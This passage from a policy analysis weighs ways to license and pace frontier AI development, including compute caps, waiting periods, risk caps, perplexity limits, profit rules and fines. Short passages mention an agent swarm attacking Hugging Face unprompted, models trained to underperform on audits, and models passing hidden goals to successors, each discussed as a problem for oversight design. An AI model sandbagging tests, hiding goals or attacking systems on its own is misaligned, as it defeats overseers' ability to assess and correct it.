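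Smaller penalties are more credible. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that US officials will take a leading product off the market, at least temporarily. A regulator could also suspend permission for a lab's next training run without interrupting service to existing customers. On Gan's main numbers, if three labs were evenly matched, a three-month delay for only one of them would reduce its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to about 29%. Officials would find this substantial loss much easier to impose than closure. They could then reserve revocation for a lab that ignored the suspension.

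### Who gets the models

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually sells its deposits to a healthier bank, and most customers hardly notice. A similar sale could work for an AI developer that lost its license for lying to examiners or neglecting security, if its models were sound. But the buyer would also get the developer's research, which could put it well ahead of its competitors, and the sale would leave fewer of them.

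If a model is too dangerous for its developer to run, a rival shouldn't run it either. Someone would have to store the weights or destroy them. A nonprofit or a cloud company could act as custodian, with no right to use the model, but it would need security strong enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. The government is the obvious alternative, since it has secure facilities and doesn't need to profit from the model.

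Intelligence agencies might want a model precisely because it is good at cyberattacks. If the government could keep and use any model it condemned, officials would have a reason to condemn the most useful ones. A licensing law could reduce this risk by giving custody to a body other than the regulator, forbidding any use except safety investigations, and setting a date for deletion. Without such terms, officials would have to choose a custodian during an emergency, and would probably choose the government.

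## Legal limits on the pace of development

The safety standard sets requirements for each model but doesn't limit how soon a lab can start the next one. A licensed lab could spend a month testing a model, pass every test, and immediately start training another. If it hired more testers and cut testing to a week, it could go faster still. In Gan's model, requiring more safety research even encouraged racing labs to speed up.

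Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, treats pace limits and safety laws as different policies and argues that someone could sensibly want only one of them. A pace limit gives people time to deal with each model before the next arrives, even if nobody has agreed on how safe a model must be. Software companies may still be recovering from one powerful hacking model when a free equivalent comes out, and Congress may take longer to pass a bill than a lab takes to produce a new generation of models. Leicht also thinks a slower pace could protect the industry from the state, because politicians are more likely to seize control of AI if the speed of development alarms them.

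*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter by lab employees, had over 1,000 signers. As the AI Futures Project quotes it, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not ask for a particular pace.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

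Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

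### Pauses and compute minimums

Within about a week of the open letter, the AI Futures Project drew up four options for a US law. The group would generally start with the easiest option and move on to better rules that need more preparation.

The easiest limit is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a lab keeps for itself. The law could enforce the pause by requiring labs to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. Auditors would then mainly check the share of compute that serves customers, and using any chip for other work would be a violation. A lab that expected a pause could still generate a stock of training data beforehand. During the pause, its engineers could look for more efficient ways to run models, which would help when training resumed. New chips would also keep arriving. If compute doubles every six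 months, as Gan assumes, a lab would end a one-year pause with four times the compute it started with.

The second option lets some research continue. Labs would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capability research, compared with 50% at racing labs in Gan's model. The auditors would need access much like an employee's to confirm that work reported as customer service is for customers. A lab could, for example, get another company to generate training data with its model, count the work as customer service, and buy the data back. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both.

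The safety minimum is harder to enforce, since most research probably improves both safety and capability. The publication requirement is meant to solve this by sharing any capability gains with rivals. But a lab that has to publish its code won't want to use the code behind its best models, so its safety research could end up focusing on less important systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, let labs keep some code secret, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the work seemed to be improving safety without improving capability much.

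Auditors would also test the labs' internal models, so that the government could tighten the minimums if capabilities kept rising quickly. A lab might train a model to do badly on these tests. Auditors could look for this by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the lab's research records for signs of such training.

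In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) offered a more detailed version in November. Each lab would log every job run on its chips and the chip-hours each job used. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, an independent auditor would verify the result, and the lab would publish it. In their example, a lab that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers would cut research to 19% and raise the share for customers to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress as AI automates AI research) by a year.

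If a cap limits research to a percentage of a lab's compute, the lab can still do more research by buying more chips, so labs would have a reason to keep competing over data centers. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed amount instead, such as 10% of the compute the lab was using at the end of 2026. If the lab's compute kept doubling every six months, that amount would be 2.5% of its total a year later.

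Compute minimums would also suit some companies better than others. Leicht mentions that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested moving more of the company's compute from research to customers, and adds that a cynic might point to Meta's weaker record on breakthroughs. A research lab with few customers, by contrast, might have to sell its services below cost or leave chips idle to reach 70%.

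### An age limit for models that do research

As an alternative to compute minimums, the AI Futures Project would bar labs from using an AI model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The regulator could easily record when each model finished training, but auditors would also have to examine what newer models were doing and decide whether any of it counted as conducting or assisting AI research. Ideally the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but the group would drop these exemptions if they made it too easy for labs to disguise other work.

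A lab might also keep improving an old model in small steps and claim it was still the same one. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem with regulating models: nobody can easily say when a retrained model becomes a new one.

An age limit on the models a lab may use for AI research has the most effect if AI greatly speeds up that research. If AI contributes little, a lab loses little by using an older model, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to object. The limit also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. Customers would probably get each model before the lab's researchers could use it to develop the next one, whereas under a release license the researchers get it first.

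The limit wouldn't remove a lead. A lab that finishes a model a month before its rival can also start using it for research a month earlier. But each round of improvement would take longer under the limit, so the lab would have fewer chances to extend its lead from one month to three.

### A cap on assessed risk

The fourth option limits the danger directly. Several outside assessors with employee-like access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and set a maximum for the average, such as 1% a month.

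The 1% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a risk cap lowers the total probability of takeover from 75% to about 40%. Probabilities don't add up neatly from month to month, but hazards do, so the first step is to convert the 40% into a cumulative hazard:

−ln(1 − 0.40) = 0.51

Three companies share this over the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff, so each may create

0.51 / (3 × 18) = 0.0095, or about 0.95% a month

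A working cap would probably slow the companies down, though, and the same 0.51 would then have to last longer. Over 30 months, each company's share is

0.51 / (3 × 30) = 0.0057, or about 0.57% a month

If the regulator kept the monthly limit at 1% per company for 30 months and all three companies used it fully, the cumulative hazard would reach 0.9 and the probability of catastrophe would be about 59%. A monthly limit therefore caps the total risk only if the regulator lowers the limit when the takeoff takes longer than expected.

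The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months, so each of three racing labs averages about 0.8% a month for the first 15 months and about 12% a month after that. A flat cap of 0.95% a month would barely constrain the labs for the first 15 months, then require them to cut their monthly risk by more than nine tenths. The AI Futures Project also expects the early stages to be safer, and would set the maximum above the average to allow for this.

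Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The FAA limits the risk of a catastrophic failure on an airplane to one in a billion per flight-hour. The group defends its figure as what the United States might achieve without help from other countries, and would adjust it as evidence came in.

Unlike a compute rule, a risk cap rewards labs for using safer methods. A lab could lower its assessed risk by choosing a design that was easier to monitor, even if it needed ten times the compute. However, auditors can't measure the risk directly, and companies would press them for low estimates. A lab could also meet a monthly limit while neglecting safety research that takes years to produce results. There is little precedent for the estimates a cap would need. METR's published review of risks at several labs gives no numerical probabilities.

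In August the AI Futures Project called this the ideal system if a government could run it well. By the end of November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog against relying on it for now. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe. Approvals would therefore rest on disputed judgments made under heavy commercial pressure, and dangerous work could continue with official approval. Labs might also avoid releasing models or testing them on risky tasks, since bad behavior would count against them.

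A rule that stops labs only when a model looks dangerous may also stop them too late. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Until the science of risk assessment improves, Westover would prefer a six-month age limit on models used for research, a tight limit on research compute, or both. The cliff argument is persuasive if the danger arrives as suddenly as in Gan's main case. If it builds slowly, regulators would have more time to correct a cap that was too loose.

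### Amodei's waiting period

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes several of them at length, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes all five:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
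2. A government agency or a licensed outside organization must test frontier models. The government can block releases, training or internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators must have employee-like access at every frontier company.
4. A much more capable model can't help improve later frontier models until a waiting period ends. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
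5. Models that reach certain capability thresholds can't go into training or use unless safety and security have improved to match.

The second principle goes further than Anthropic's framework of June 2026, which would not have let the agency act on its own opinion of the risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei treats the whole list as a minimum. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that followed the law could still be sued for negligence.

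Only the waiting period limits a lab's speed regardless of its safety record. The fifth principle is what Leicht calls a safety gate, which a lab could pass as fast as it liked if its safety work kept up. Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an agreement with China.

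Lifland nonetheless likes the waiting period and estimates its effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If a wait of 60 to 90 days started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges. Labs can continue their research with the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra help the new model would have given.

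Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Its researchers won't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable during that time, although they may use it for safety and security. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the takeoff. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between this wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone to the pressure on labs to please investors. One would also expect such a gap if Anthropic thinks a common rule would hurt it less than acting alone.

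Häggström had earlier compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Even if recursive self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 12 weeks.

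Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first main stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But other research continued, and Lifland's model estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Postponing one stage of development can therefore improve a lab's security considerably with little effect on its pace.

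According to Parekh, Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. On Gan's main numbers, even if the full six-week delay lasted until the end of the takeoff, the chance of one of three evenly matched labs winning the commercial prize would fall only from 33% to 31%. This suggests that labs could show more restraint of this kind than they have so far without much reducing their chances, though the model leaves out the customers and investors they might lose in the meantime.

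### Limits based on perplexity

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in late November that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. The limits would be based on measurements of what models can do, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure.

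Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, the same as a uniform random choice among eight tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

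Each lab would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The limits could also use other measurements. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as accepting that publishing them shows competitors where the company stands. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such openness makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

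One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it captures gains from using chips more efficiently. Much of the recent progress seems to have come from such gains, as a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz points out. If a lab finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with half the chips, a compute limit misses the improvement, but the model's perplexity still shows how good it is.

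Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing its figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as a limit, which a complete pacing system would have to make up for. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave well, mainly by rewarding successful answers.

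A limit on perplexity alone would give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without crossing the limit. A lab might also game the measure by leaving out training text that resembles the test passages, so that its model scored worse without being much less useful.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models that anyone can download, an overall capability score rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did for the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading labs, a strict cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect would probably be smaller, because labs had no reason to avoid pretraining during the period studied. Under a cap, they would put much more money and talent into the stages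 that perplexity doesn't measure.

### What a year of delay could achieve

In Gan's model, a common rule with no limit on delay stretches the takeoff to 69 months, which a government worried about foreign rivals may not accept. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Gan also models a common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months, which is a more realistic comparison, though Gan states a different purpose for it. The best such rule limits capability research to 7.7% of compute. It lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

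This rule achieves about 40% of the unlimited rule's improvement with less than a quarter of the delay, but it still leaves close to an even chance of disaster. Labs wouldn't follow either rule voluntarily.

A steady cap on research also adds most of its time early. Gan's equations give these periods for several caps, including the 15% that Larsen and Dean use and the 5% that the August compute minimums would leave:

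| Compute for capability research | First half of the distance | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 15 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
| 15% | 22 months | 3.5 months | 25 months |
| 7.7% | 26 months | 3.8 months | 30 months |
| 5% | 29 months | 4.0 months | 33 months |

With a constant compute share of 7.7%, about 11 of the 12 extra months come in the first half, although most of the danger comes in the second. The early months still add to safety knowledge, but the AI Futures Project would rather have the time near the end, when stronger AI systems could help with safety research. It considers this early timing a serious weakness of constant compute shares. It finds that an age limit on research models works somewhat better, allowing faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones.

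The group's members agree that strict legal limits should start around the time AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose them immediately. Waiting would save the slowdown for the more dangerous period, but a government that waits might change its mind, or might still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when AI passes the next one. All of them would start testing moderate limits now to give auditors practice.

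### Compute rules or risk judgments

If a lab found that its newest model had been trying to pass its hidden goals on to its successor, a compute cap would still let the lab use the model for research within its 5%. Under a risk cap, the assessors would raise their estimate of the risk, and the lab would probably have to withdraw the model until it found a fix. A risk cap could also let a lab with strong evidence of safety go faster than one without. If everyone involved is honest and competent, a risk cap is more precise than a compute cap.

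Compute rules hold up better than risk limits when officials are dishonest. An official who disliked one company couldn't use a 15% cap that applies to every company to punish it without slowing its rivals too. A company could bribe an auditor to ignore chips doing forbidden research, but investigators could still find out whether the chips had done it. If the law instead limits risk to 1% a month, and two companies are assessed at 0.8% and 1.2%, the second has to stop. If it suspects that the assessors favored its competitor, it has no obvious way to prove this, because honest experts could easily disagree by that much. Westover raises the same worry about favoritism.

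Companies can get around both input limits and rules that rely on risk assessments. Leicht thinks input limits such as compute caps are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. Risk assessors are open to persuasion, and a lab knows far more about its models than they do. Leicht thinks a sustainable system would combine input limits, safety gates and limits on the speed of progress in sequence.

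Starting with compute rules would be sensible because regulators could enforce them while risk assessment was still immature. A power to stop a particular dangerous model would also be useful from the beginning. Lifland expects decisions under such a power to be contested, but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. But if regulators controlled the pace of development mainly through that power, every decision about speed would also be a decision about a particular company.

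### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Some politicians may want to ban recursive self-improvement outright. Leicht imagines them calling in the labs' chief executives and telling them it is now illegal, but considers this poor policy. Such an order would leave unclear what the executives had to stop doing.

Even people who want limits define recursive self-improvement differently. In September Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. Parekh reserves the term for AI that designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved, and thinks the industry is one stage short of that. A ban based on Amodei's usage would stop work already under way, but one based on Parekh's definition would stop nothing yet. A lab could also avoid the narrower ban later by keeping one person in the process to approve whatever the AI suggested.

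Amodei accepts in the November essay that the term covers a wide range of activities. For years, labs have used AI to filter training data and speed up the mathematical operations on their chips, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme, AI systems could build one successor after another without people intervening or understanding what was happening. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two without classifying every use. It bars a new model from all of this work for 60 to 90 days, then allows all of it.

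This rule replaces one hard definition with several easier ones. The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might release a series of small improvements that add up to a significant one. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the rule would cover every such step. Officials would also have to decide what counts as enhancing a future model. For example, fixing a bug that a new model found in a lab's training software might make the system more secure and also speed up the next training run.

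Leicht would have the law limit how much capabilities could advance in a given time. A lab that started a runaway cycle would then break the limit, regardless of what anyone called the cycle. The regulator could enforce the limit without knowing how much of the research AI had done, but it would need a reliable measure of capability, and the dispute over perplexity shows how far labs are from agreeing on one.

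Compute caps need a definition of capability research, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't give a precise one. They would count any work that has some benefit to capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They don't think borderline cases matter much as long as labs can't make large advances with compute that falls outside the cap. This broad definition makes evasion harder, but it also puts some safety work under the cap. If a lab could use only 15% of its compute for everything in this category, it would have to choose between safety experiments that happen to improve its models and research meant to improve them, and commercial pressure would favor the second.

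## What licensing does to profits and competition

A rule on testing or pace changes both how a lab develops AI and how much it can earn, and those earnings are a large part of why labs hurry. A license costs money to comply with, protects its holders from competition by companies that can't get one, and can make leading the market worth more or less.

The cost of compliance probably matters least. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that pace, a license that cost the company $500 million a year in tests, security and fees would take less than 1% of its revenue. The cost gives a lab no reason to slow down, because the lab pays the same amount whether it finishes first or last. In Gan's model, the cost would speed labs up slightly, because it reduces B, the business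 that each lab keeps whoever leads, which makes the prize Π a larger share of what the labs stand to gain.

Protection from newcomers can slow the race if it helps every licensed lab. If a licensing law keeps out companies that would have undercut the weakest lab on price, that lab's business becomes more valuable, so it has less to fear from coming last. But if the protection mainly lets the leader charge more, winning becomes more valuable, and every lab has more reason to hurry.

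### A safer model and a bigger prize

Licensing can make AI safer and also make winning the race more valuable. For example, a bank may refuse to let AI make payments because it can't tell which models are safe. Once a regulator vouches for the licensed models, the bank can buy one, and it will probably choose the most capable. Licensing has then created a new market, and most of it goes to the leading lab.

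Gan varies both the number of labs and the prize share, meaning the prize as a fraction of everything the industry will own:

| | Hurdle for one more month | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, prize share 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| Three labs, prize share 0.5 (main example) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs, prize share 0.75 | 12% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
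| Two labs, same prize as the main example | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Four labs, same prize as the main example | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

With three labs, halving the prize share from 0.5 to 0.25 requires either cutting the prize by two-thirds or tripling the value of each lab's secure business. The share is Π/(Π + 3B), where Π is the prize and B is the value of each lab's secure business, so the prize is worth 3B at a share of 0.5 and only B at a share of 0.25.

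If a license makes every lab double its safety share from 5% to 10% of compute and the prize stays the same, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 67.5%. If the license also makes the prize 50% larger, the labs in Gan's model raise their research share to the maximum of 90%, and the probability falls only to about 73%. The larger prize therefore cancels roughly three-quarters of the benefit.

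A regulator could counter this by making a short lead worth less. For instance, if it approved models in batches, every lab that qualified in the same quarter could launch on the same day, and a lab would usually gain nothing by finishing three weeks before a rival. In the model, halving the contest sensitivity κ has the same effect as halving the prize share, reducing research to 8% of compute and the risk to 49%. But labs would rush to meet each cut-off date, since missing it would delay their launch by three months.

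### Two licensees or four

On these numbers, a government that wanted a slower race might consider licensing only two labs. Each lab would then take into account half of the shared danger instead of a third, and would have one rival to take customers from instead of two.

The size of this effect depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds the same danger regardless of how many others there are, the hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so the number of labs hardly changes how fast each one goes. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, but mainly because more companies are doing something dangerous.

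The prize might also grow if only two labs could compete for it. If it tripled, the hurdle for two labs in the main version would rise from 5.0% to 6.6%, undoing about half of the improvement from removing the third lab.

Customers would probably pay more, because a company with only one licensed rival would have less need to cut prices. Price cuts helped OpenAI regain momentum in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Higher prices could help slow the race, at customers' expense. If they made the second-placed lab's business much more profitable, B would rise, and losing the race would matter less.

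Licensing would also concentrate power. Wheeler, in the Brookings article, calls a license an "act of exclusion" and says that when his agency licensed the airwaves, license holders became near-monopolies and then used their economic power to gain political power. Two AI companies that supplied every bank, hospital and ministry would have at least as much influence, and a regulator could hardly revoke one company's license without leaving the other a monopoly.

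Frontier AI development is already hard to enter, even where no license is required. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal point out that advanced chips and the machines that make them come from monopolies or near-monopolies, and that only a few companies in the world can afford large-scale cloud infrastructure. Thomas argues that compliance adds little to these costs. But it could still stop a newcomer with a much cheaper method, who might be able to pay for the computing but not for two years of paperwork.

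A regulator doesn't have to limit the number of licenses. AI models don't interfere with each other the way two radio stations on one frequency do, so the regulator can license every developer that meets the standard. Doing so gives up any slowdown that comes from having fewer labs, and the pace of development then has to be controlled by rules that address it directly.

### Revenue targets and spending commitments

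In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). Staff are to plan for the next six months instead of the next two years, so an extra month of safety testing would take up a sixth of the planning period.

OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below target. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and Constantin describes it as struggling to raise another $20 billion. The company also spent more than it earned in 2025, with spending of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

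In Gan's model, labs discount the future at 3% a year. If they discounted it at 12% and the contest stayed the same, the racing hurdle would rise from 8.3% to 10.5%, enough to push the labs to the maximum of 95% research. A company under pressure to produce revenue within six months may well discount the future at more than 12% a year.

Anthropic has made larger commitments, totaling roughly $900 billion and mostly for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Its customers have committed to much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half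 of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the share sale, nearly enough for two years of such bills with no revenue. Shareholders also have limited power to hurry the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires it to balance their interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders can still sell, though, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise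 money or keep staff whose pay includes shares.

A common limit on research might ease some of this pressure. By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so most of its computing spending went to developing future models. If every lab had to do less research, none would fall behind the others by cutting back, and each could sell its spare capacity. But prices would probably fall if they all sold at once, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

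### Taxing the prize

A government could also act on profits directly. An ordinary tax on profits wouldn't slow the race in Gan's model, because a 30% tax, for example, would reduce both the prize for arriving first and the labs' secure business by 30%. Labs would be poorer, but arriving first would still increase their wealth by the same proportion.

An excess-profit tax falls only on profits above a set level, so it can take more from the winner than from the others. To lower the prize share from 0.5 to 0.25, the government would have to take two-thirds of the prize and none of the rest. Several countries taxed excess profits at rates above two-thirds during the world wars, but those taxes were expected to be temporary, and governments could use peacetime profits as a baseline. AI companies have no normal year to serve as one. They can also reduce their tax bills by spending more. At a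 rate of two-thirds, an extra dollar of deductible research costs a profitable lab only 33 cents. If the law let labs deduct all their spending on research compute, the tax could end up subsidizing the race it was meant to slow.

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a voluntary promise by a company to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of the world's annual output. That threshold would now be more than $1 trillion a year, many times any AI lab's revenue. A company might agree because making the promise costs it almost nothing at the time. The clause would spread the gains if one lab came to dominate the economy.

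A clause committing labs to give away half of their profits above a threshold would probably do little to slow them down. A lab deciding whether to test for another month is thinking about this year's customers, whose payments fall far below the threshold. The clause would affect a lab racing for a large part of the world economy, but that lab would still keep a fortune. A company that powerful might also be hard to hold to its promise.

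### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once limited its investors' returns. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Later caps were negotiated with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

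A cap of 100 times their investment affects investors only if the company succeeds on a huge scale, so they still have the ordinary reasons to want fast growth. The cap also didn't reduce what OpenAI as a whole could earn, since the nonprofit would receive the rest. A nonprofit that expects to spend the surplus on good causes may want to win as much as any shareholder does.

OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure. Investors could put their money into rivals that had no cap, so OpenAI was at a disadvantage, like a lab that slows down alone. A license that capped every developer's profits would remove that disadvantage, though investors could still choose other industries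 or foreign labs.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion and will get more if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to *Built to benefit everyone*, by the board's chair (Taylor, 2025). The shares it received were about a quarter of the company at the time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also gave the nonprofit a veto over new models. The nonprofit can use the veto to stop a dangerous release, but doing so would probably lower the value of its own shares.

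### Regulating labs like electric utilities

Sitaraman and Pascal want to regulate private AI companies like public utilities, to encourage competition and prevent abuses of power. Utility law often requires a company to serve all customers on equal terms, and in many cases the regulator also sets prices. Under the traditional American method, prices cover the company's running costs plus a fair return on its capital, such as power stations and cables.

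This would shrink the prize, because the leading lab couldn't charge whatever its customers were willing to pay. But the method has a well-known flaw, which the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. Let K be the firm's capital, s the return that the regulator allows and c what the capital costs the firm. When the limit binds, revenue minus running costs equals sK, so

profit = sK − cK = (s − c)K

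If the allowed return s is higher than the cost of capital c, the firm can earn more only by owning more capital. For example, with an allowed return of 10% and a cost of 7%, a lab with $100 billion of data centers would make $3 billion a year, and one with $150 billion would make $4.5 billion. Firms therefore tend to buy more capital than they need to serve their customers at the lowest cost, which is called the Averch–Johnson effect. Estimates of the size of this effect differ among studies of electric utilities.

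A lab under this rule would have a financial reason to own as much compute as the regulator allowed, and a reason not to find ways to serve its customers with fewer chips. It would still profit from winning customers, since a larger market would justify more data centers. Unneeded chips, unlike an unneeded power station, could be used to train the next model. Capping the percentage of compute used for research wouldn't prevent this, since the amount allowed would grow with the lab's total compute.

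Utility regulators have partial remedies. They can refuse a return on equipment that isn't serving customers, which here would exclude chips used for research. They can set s close to c, but a firm that earns no more than its costs will struggle to attract investors. Or they can cap prices for several years and let the firm keep whatever it saves, so that extra capital brings no extra profit. A price cap suits a product like electricity, which hardly changes. With AI, the regulator would have to decide what each new model was worth, and a generous price would restore the prize.

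Labs also rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Utilities usually recover rent from their customers at cost, with no profit on top, so a lab regulated like a utility would prefer to own its data centers. The regulator would also have to decide whether customers should pay for commitments a lab had already made. If they had to, customers would bear the loss from overbuilding, and labs would have less reason to be careful about how much compute they ordered.

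### Fines and damages

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in enough revenue to cover New York's maximum fine for a first violation in about eight minutes. The European Union's maximum fine, which grows with revenue, would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

A lab deciding whether to break a rule to save time compares the fine with what it would lose by waiting. On Gan's main numbers, a month's delay at one of three evenly matched labs lowers its expected value by about 2.5%, because it becomes less likely to win the prize. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is nearly $44 billion, more than 20 times the European fine, even before allowing for the chance that no one catches the lab. The comparison is rough, because a stock-market value isn't the same as the value in the model, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Fines of this size can make labs file their reports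 on time but can't make a lab give up a lead.

Fines scaled to revenue also don't reflect what a lab gains by keeping its strongest model for its own research, since that model brings in no revenue directly. A fine based on the company's market value or compute spending would match that gain more closely.

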